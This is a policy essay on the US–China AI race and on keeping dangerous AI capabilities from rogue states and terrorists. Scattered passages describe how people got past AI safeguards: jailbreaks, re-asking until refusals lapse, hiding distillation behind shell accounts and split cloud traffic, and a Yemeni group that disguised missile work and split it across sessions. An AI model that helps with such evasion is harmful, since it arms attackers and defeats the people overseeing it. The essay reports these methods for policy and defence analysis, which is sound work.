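Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and some people immediately concluded that China had caught up. The Information reported that K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard run by the evaluation company Arena, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12.

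K3 did worse on tests that Moonshot didn't choose, such as the British and American governments' simulated network attack. The best Chinese open-weight model was about eight months behind American models in the American government's April test and three months behind on Raschka's index in December. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't prove that the gap shrank by five months. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities was still six to seven months. K3 made a long American lead in coding hard to believe, but it changed the estimates for hacking much less.

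The House committees go further and say that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In September an American developer reported that it could write complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month lag is hardly different from six, but by September anyone could download a model with those abilities.

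Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 challenged the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model that only imitated others would not be expected to beat them. But the intelligence agencies say Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its K2 and K3 models. A developer can combine the strengths of several models, and can surpass them all if it uses them as graders.

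Fable 5 probably doesn't explain most of K3's ability. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone from June 12 until July 1, so Moonshot could have used it for only about 15 of the 34 days before the announcement. Pretraining a model as large as K3 probably takes months. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to improve K3 in the later stages of training, which is where the agencies say it used them, but it still had to build a very strong model first.

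Measuring distillation's contribution properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Indirect evidence is ambiguous. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could developers concentrating on skills that customers pay for.

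CNAS infers that distillation works partly from the companies' behaviour, since firms in such a competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much on it otherwise. The newsletter interconnect argued that independent laboratories such as Moonshot and DeepSeek distil because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies have their own. But Anthropic later traced the largest campaign to distil its models to Alibaba, one of those large companies, so distillation evidently offers something that plentiful data doesn't. It is reasonable to believe that distillation helps a good deal, but nobody has shown whether ending it would lengthen the American lead by one month or by twelve.

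### The compute gap

China's shortage of chips is the main reason to think the United States could lengthen its lead. Anthropic's paper on 2028 cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period, since the ratio would fall from 4 to 2 percent if Huawei's output rose by 25 percent and Nvidia's by 150 percent.

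Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to American chips. That estimate therefore doesn't describe the present gap. The Huawei forecast doesn't either, because it leaves out the smuggled and rented American chips that Chinese laboratories also use. Anthropic cites both figures to argue for tighter controls.

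A rough calculation can turn a compute gap into a delay. If the compute behind the best models grows by the same factor each year in both countries, then

delay in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth)

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, a figure chosen for illustration. A country with one-eleventh of its rival's compute would be log 11 / log 4 years behind, or about 21 months. That is within the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, but much longer than the three to eight months that most tests suggest. Distillation and the American chips that China still gets may explain part of the difference. Chinese laboratories may also concentrate more of their chips on training a few models, or use their chips more efficiently.

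A country with fewer chips can still train one very large model, as K3 shows, but it has fewer chips left to run experiments and serve customers. The shortage would matter more if AI took over AI research, because the number of automated researchers a country could run would depend on its chips. If two countries had equally good models but one had 11 times the compute, it could run 110,000 automated researchers while the other ran 10,000. The United States could therefore pull ahead during an intelligence explosion even if it and China entered it with similar models.

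### Smuggled and rented chips

Prosecutors allege that the servers in the Supermicro case were worth $2.5 billion, but they have yet to prove the charges. At an assumed price of $400,000 for a server with eight advanced chips, that would buy about 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips, enough for a serious training cluster. The case suggests that smuggling can be large enough to matter to a frontier laboratory and that the authorities can uncover it, though nobody knows how many shipments they miss. DeepSeek trained its latest model as of May on banned American chips, according to US government and media reports that Anthropic cites.

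Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Nvidia would benefit from looser export controls, so it has little reason to exaggerate the smuggling. Huang said the company had complied with the controls, and Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The testimony did not settle how much responsibility a manufacturer has for chips that its customers resell.

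Chinese companies can use American chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The bill that the House passed in January would close this loophole.

Renting has one advantage over smuggling for the United States, because someone outside China keeps the chips and could cut off a Chinese customer if relations broke down. But the customer can take home the finished weights, so a cut-off after the training run would come too late. A company could also evade a new law by renting through a shell company, unless data centres had to find out who really owned their customers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran a service that resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious connection to it.

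### Whether chip controls will keep working

Chinese AI executives say that a lack of compute holds them back, and they blame export controls. Anthropic quotes one, at a large cloud company, who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says Chinese laboratories talk about the constraint "all the time". Executives who want to buy more American chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but they would have little reason to want those chips if Chinese ones were just as good.

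China's chipmakers also can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, or make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly. Only a few companies, mostly in the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, supply these technologies, so a small group of governments can restrict them.

Critics think the controls will defeat their own purpose. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience it would otherwise have had to win by competing against a better product. Beijing has apparently refused to buy the chips that the United States newly permitted, which suggests that it values this protected market. Anthropic replies that China launched Made in China 2025 and its national chip fund years before the controls. The House Select Committee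 on China likewise wrote in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) that Beijing "wants control of the full AI stack". These are good reasons to think the Chinese government would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. The controls may still have changed what Chinese companies want, because many of them would have kept buying from Nvidia.

The chokepoints could also become less effective. Chinese factories can still use older deep ultraviolet lithography machines and get foreign companies to service some of them. China can partly make up for worse chips by using more of them, since it has plenty of electricity. Every algorithmic improvement also lets a developer do more with the chips it already has. Anthropic answers that researchers need compute to discover such improvements, so a country with more chips will find more of them. But a country can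 also copy other countries' improvements once they leak or are published.

The case for export controls on chips depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would need 15 years to match American chips if it could buy them freely, but only ten if the controls spurred it to develop its own. The controls would hold China back for most of the first ten years and help it after that. The United States should accept that tradeoff if AI is going to transform military power by 2030, but the controls may have created a stronger rival if the transformation takes until 2040. People who expect an intelligence explosion soon therefore tend to find the case for controls much stronger than people who expect slow progress do.

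By making chips scarce, controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish models that any government or group can use. Chan argues that a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still gain influence by releasing a strong model's weights for others to run.

### Keeping distillers out

Alibaba's traffic to Claude peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, which an ordinary company running a few AI coding agents could easily match, so counting each account's requests is a poor way to find distillers. Anthropic instead looks for signs that many accounts belong to the same organisation, and can ask users it suspects to prove their identity. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

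Many people use American models through intermediaries. Cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to Claude and promise customers not to share their questions and answers with the model's developer. A distiller can divide its requests among several clouds so that each company sees only some of them. It can also use "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access to people in countries where the laboratories don't operate. Stronger identity checks at every seller would help, but legitimate customers would lose some privacy.

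Laboratories can also make their answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and newer versions stop new accounts from altering the earlier part of a conversation to extract the reasoning. The intelligence agencies suggest secretly giving altered answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

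Some of these measures work. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. But its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A distiller needs only one good source, so a careful laboratory can protect its own model and still not protect the American lead. This is the best argument for laboratories to share information with each other, as Anthropic and the agencies want, although privacy promises and other legal limits restrict such sharing.

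### The order against Fable 5

The US government briefly tried a much blunter limit on access. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for the company. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

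The government never published the order. Its probable legal basis was a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department had often used this power to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

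The department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The episode showed that the government can cut off a frontier model within hours. It also showed that nationality is a poor test for access, because Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too. The order would not have stopped the main distillation campaign. It restricted none of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which Alibaba targeted from May to July. To stop that campaign by limiting access, the government would have had to suspend models that many ordinary businesses depended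 on.

### Penalties

Punishing the companies that distill American models would spare other customers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish distillers, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April. In June the White House ordered agencies to work with AI companies against distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Z.ai's record supports his doubt, since the company was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it, and still produced the most capable open-weight model for hacking that American government testers had seen.

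Penalties that drive away Chinese companies' customers might hurt more. The House committees say leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses, which the state helps them sustain, and have begun trying to earn money from the foreign businesses that adopted their cheap models. The committees want to find out which American companies use those models and to build a competitively priced American alternative. If the alternative succeeded, Chinese developers would lose revenue even without proof of distillation. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can rename it and build it into another product, so a ban on using Chinese models would be much harder to enforce than a ban on buying Chinese telephone equipment.

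## Whether rogue states and terrorists can be denied dangerous capabilities

Open-weight models also reach governments and groups that could never train their own. *Situational Awareness* suggests that North Korea's biological weapons programme may be limited mainly by what its small circle of top scientists can do. Superintelligence could do their work, so Aschenbrenner fears blackmail with biological weapons. He argues that technology has steadily made destruction cheaper, and he expects superintelligence to continue the trend, perhaps until even terrorist groups can afford weapons of mass destruction.

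Biological weapons programmes have needed many scientists. The Soviet programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research, according to Anthropic. A small country would struggle to recruit that many, but AI might make doing so unnecessary. By December 2025, AI models were better than people with doctorates at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions and at planning and troubleshooting experiments, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute.

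Terrorists need more than good advice to make a weapon. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Aum as a group with limited expertise and argue that similar groups could do far worse with AI. Yet Aum had trained scientists and plenty of money, and even so its attempts to use biological weapons apparently killed nobody. Advice from AI might have corrected some of its mistakes, but the cult would still have needed people who could do the laboratory work.

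North Korea can already threaten mass death with its nuclear weapons. A new disease would be harder to trace than a missile, but it might also spread to North Koreans. AI could make a bigger difference to a poor government or a terrorist group that has no weapon capable of killing on that scale.

### A threshold instead of a lead

A rogue state or terrorist group needs only an AI good enough to help with a terrible attack, not the best one in the world. A two-year American lead might decide a contest with China, but it wouldn't make a weaker model that could help someone start a pandemic any less dangerous.

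Deterrence is also less reliable against rogue states and terrorists. The threat of retaliation might restrain North Korea's rulers, who have a regime to lose, but only if the United States could tell who had attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could make cyberattacks harder to trace, which would tempt attackers who expect to escape blame. The threat of retaliation also does little to deter terrorists who are willing to die. The paper therefore relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain the superpowers, but proposes keeping dangerous capabilities away from everyone else.

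The number of possible attackers matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups would each have a 1 percent chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63 percent. Cutting each group's chance to 0.1 percent would reduce the total to about 10 percent. Imperfect barriers are therefore well worth having, but a barrier that stops 99 groups can still fail because of the hundredth.

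### The open-weight clock

If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by N months, then

date anyone can download a capability = date it appears in a closed model + N

Perfect security at American laboratories would not stop open-weight models from eventually gaining dangerous capabilities, because the developers of those models don't need to steal weights. They can build their own models, with or without distillation.

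Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that downloadable models trail closed ones in hacking by six to seven months, which is a reasonable current figure. At that rate, a hacking ability that first appeared in a closed model in December 2026 would be downloadable in June or July 2027. The lag has sometimes been shorter. GLM-5.3 reportedly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits after only five months.

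AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was four months behind on short tasks that test particular skills and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks, where a model has to plan and carry out dozens of steps by itself. AISI considers the result on long attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. But if it is right, unskilled attackers, who need the model to do everything, will have to wait longer than skilled ones for open-weight models to catch up.

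The estimates measure the time between one public release and another. If a laboratory keeps a new model to itself for three months before releasing it, an N of six or seven months means the world has nine or ten months from when the capability first exists. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

The handful of mostly Chinese companies that publish their best models could decide to stop, which would keep rogue states and terrorists from getting more capable models this way. But the companies could not recall models they had already released, because people would have copied the files.

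### The chips and skills a user would still need

Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of hardware, but far less than training it. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them just to hold Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights. These would fit in three standard servers with eight chips each. Renting all 24 chips at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $1,700 a day, which a small criminal gang could afford.

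Eventually, users may not need to rent computing power from a cloud company. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the capabilities of frontier models became available within a year in models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. A cloud company could notice a suspicious customer, but it would not see what people run on their own computers.

What else an attacker would need depends on the weapon.

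| Kind of attack | What a model could supply | What the attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Software flaws, exploits, and much of the work of running the attack | A target and usually a first way into its network |
| Conventional weapons | Guidance and targeting software | Materials, manufacturing equipment and real tests |
| Biological weapons | Research planning and advice on failed experiments | Materials, a laboratory and skilled hands |

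Hacking has the fewest physical obstacles, and AI has already lowered the other obstacles to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes two people, apparently undergraduates in China's Hunan province, who used groups of AI agents against roughly 50 organisations and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. They used Claude, a closed model, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

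Open-weight models still had important limits in July. Kimi K3 was given 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and it never turned one into the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

There is a similar gap in how well models write software for conventional weapons. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models wrote software to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle. When the vehicle was parked and brightly coloured, software by Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 80 percent of launches, compared with 15 percent for the open-weight Kimi K3. Across all nine difficulty levels, the success rates were 20 percent and 1.6 percent. Anthropic,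 which competes with the makers of open-weight models, did not find these results reassuring, because the models had worked without the internet or human help and a real weapons engineer would have both.

### What attackers have done so far

The most serious weapons case in Anthropic's September report involved a group in northern Yemen. Its members used Claude in place of software engineers on three programmes, which included a guided rocket and a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the group disguised what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions, so no single conversation revealed the whole plan.

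The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. But by the time the company banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that would keep working without Claude.

This case supports Aschenbrenner's claim that AI can substitute for scarce experts. It also shows that a lack of experts is not the only limit, since the group already had hardware and engineering knowledge and its rocket still seems to have failed. The Iranian operations in the report involved surveillance, so they provide little evidence about weapons.

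The five biological cases are harder to interpret. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm. In one case, a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its services spent weeks planning research on a virus that could have become more dangerous to people. Anthropic's filters kept that work off its stronger models, and the company judged that the weak models the scientist used had provided mainly clerical help.

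Another case shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. A service that secretly resold access to Claude served dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions. When customers complained about refusals, the service's developer began sending sensitive questions to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks behind them, but the operator returned within days.

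Terrorists are also increasingly using language models to develop weapons and plan attacks, according to *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's account of an event it held alongside the UN General Assembly. The claim is broad, and a plan written with AI may be no better than one written without it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the first major AI-enabled attack as still to come and makes nine testable predictions about how it will happen.

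### Safeguards on open models

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training can be weak. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of such requests in the American government's 2025 test. Results for newer Chinese models are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

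One Chinese model refused none of ten tasks that required it to build exploits step by step, because nothing in them sounded malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

All these tests measure how easily someone can misuse a model by typing requests. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, so even a model with a perfect score would offer little protection against a determined user. Z.ai added more safeguards to GLM-5.3, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to a wire report by Baptista and Chen. These can work on Z.ai's own servers, but people who download the model can leave them out.

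Developers could at least find out how dangerous a model is before they publish it, allowing for changes users could make. Few do so adequately. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND paper by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), proposed ways to test for the particular risks of open release and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met the first four of the paper's criteria, and most met none. This is evidence of poor testing and doesn't mean that the other 36 families were dangerous, but for most of them the public has to trust that they weren't.

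Closed models are not secure either. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that researchers had bypassed the safety restrictions of four chatbots and obtained information useful for planning violence, according to Political Wire's *American AI Models Could Be Turned Against U.S* (2026). The companies that run closed models can at least fix the weakness and ban the user.

### Controlling chips, weights and models

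*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes three ways to keep dangerous AI from rogue states and terrorists, each borrowed from controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The first way to deny them these capabilities is to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that chips were in their recorded locations, with the help of cameras that reveal tampering, and confirm that owners had destroyed old ones. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known points, so it could be designed to shut down in a forbidden country. It could also need regular permission to keep working, or be unable to connect to chips that aren't on an approved list.

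Export controls on chips would make it hard for North Korea to train a frontier model. They would do less to stop it from running a model that somebody else had published, because the two dozen chips needed to run one are much easier to hide than the 100,000 needed to train one, and North Korea could rent them under a false name. The controls would therefore have to cover cloud companies, which would need to know who their customers were. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

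The second proposal is to protect the weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, a standard that might not keep out North Korea's hackers. The paper also proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. According to the paper, public release could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, which has less reason than a terrorist to start a pandemic.

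The third is to build safeguards into the models the public uses. Companies would train models to refuse, filter questions and answers, and check the identity of customers who want sensitive abilities. The government would test models for dangerous capabilities and clarify who is liable for harm. Anthropic's filters let through most of the work on toxins in its biological cases because the same research could produce medicines, and the company concluded that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it trusts.

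The second and third proposals depend on developers keeping control of their most dangerous models. A ban on publishing them would do little good without China, whose companies make the best open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might agree out of self-interest, just as it and the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States on controlling weapons of mass destruction. Chinese leaders do not want terrorists to have a pandemic weapon, but open models bring Chinese companies customers and influence. A ban limited to the most dangerous biological abilities would hurt those companies less than a ban on all open models.

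The United States has not restrained its own developers in this way. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open models to malicious groups.

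### The nuclear record

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks take nuclear nonproliferation as their model, which has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. No terrorist group has obtained a nuclear weapon.

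North Korea is the clearest failure of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in the early 1990s inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. It agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and new reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions and threats have not made it give up its weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

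North Korea was poor and isolated, but it was determined enough to build a nuclear weapon despite having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its first test came 21 years after it joined, which gave other governments time to negotiate, inspect and impose sanctions. With AI, governments have only months before open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the most capable models.

The nuclear rules could also survive a failure. North Korea's bomb did not give other countries the means to build one, because each new nuclear power needed its own uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce. Once an AI model is published, everyone can download the same file. Advanced chips are scarce and hard to make, like uranium, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but someone using a published model does not have to acquire them and can rent them for a day.

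Biological weapons are a closer comparison for the proposed ban on publishing model weights. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors to uncover the expansion. A ban on publishing weights would be easier to check, because a developer can't offer a model to the whole world in secret. Governments would still have to agree on how to test for the forbidden ability, and act before people had downloaded the file.

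### Defending against attacks that can't be prevented

If dangerous capabilities are going to spread, governments can use the time beforehand to make attacks less harmful. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an open model that is as good.

How much defenders achieve depends on how fast they repair vulnerable systems. If they repaired 20 percent of the remaining systems each month, 41 percent would still be vulnerable after four months and 21 percent after seven. If they repaired only 5 percent a month, 70 percent would still be vulnerable after seven months. These rates are invented, but hospitals, water companies and power stations are often slow to make repairs. Some can't interrupt their service to install an update, and some rely on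 software whose maker has gone out of business.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, an AI company, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both can be right, since the same model may help a well-staffed software company and endanger a small hospital.

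Defenders are further behind in biology than in hacking. Nobody can start making a vaccine against a new disease until they know what the disease is. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast, but the gap of about 11 months was still longer than the current lag of open models in hacking.

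Some defences don't require knowing which disease to expect. Companies that make DNA can screen their customers and refuse orders for dangerous sequences, which would obstruct attackers whichever AI model had advised them. Better ventilation and stocks of protective masks would slow many airborne diseases, and routine testing of sewage could reveal an outbreak earlier. Governments would have to pay for these measures before any attack and keep paying if none came. The measures would probably also save many lives in an ordinary pandemic, which makes them easier to justify than a defence useful only against terrorists. But they would not protect the first people infected, so a group that wanted to kill only those people could still succeed.
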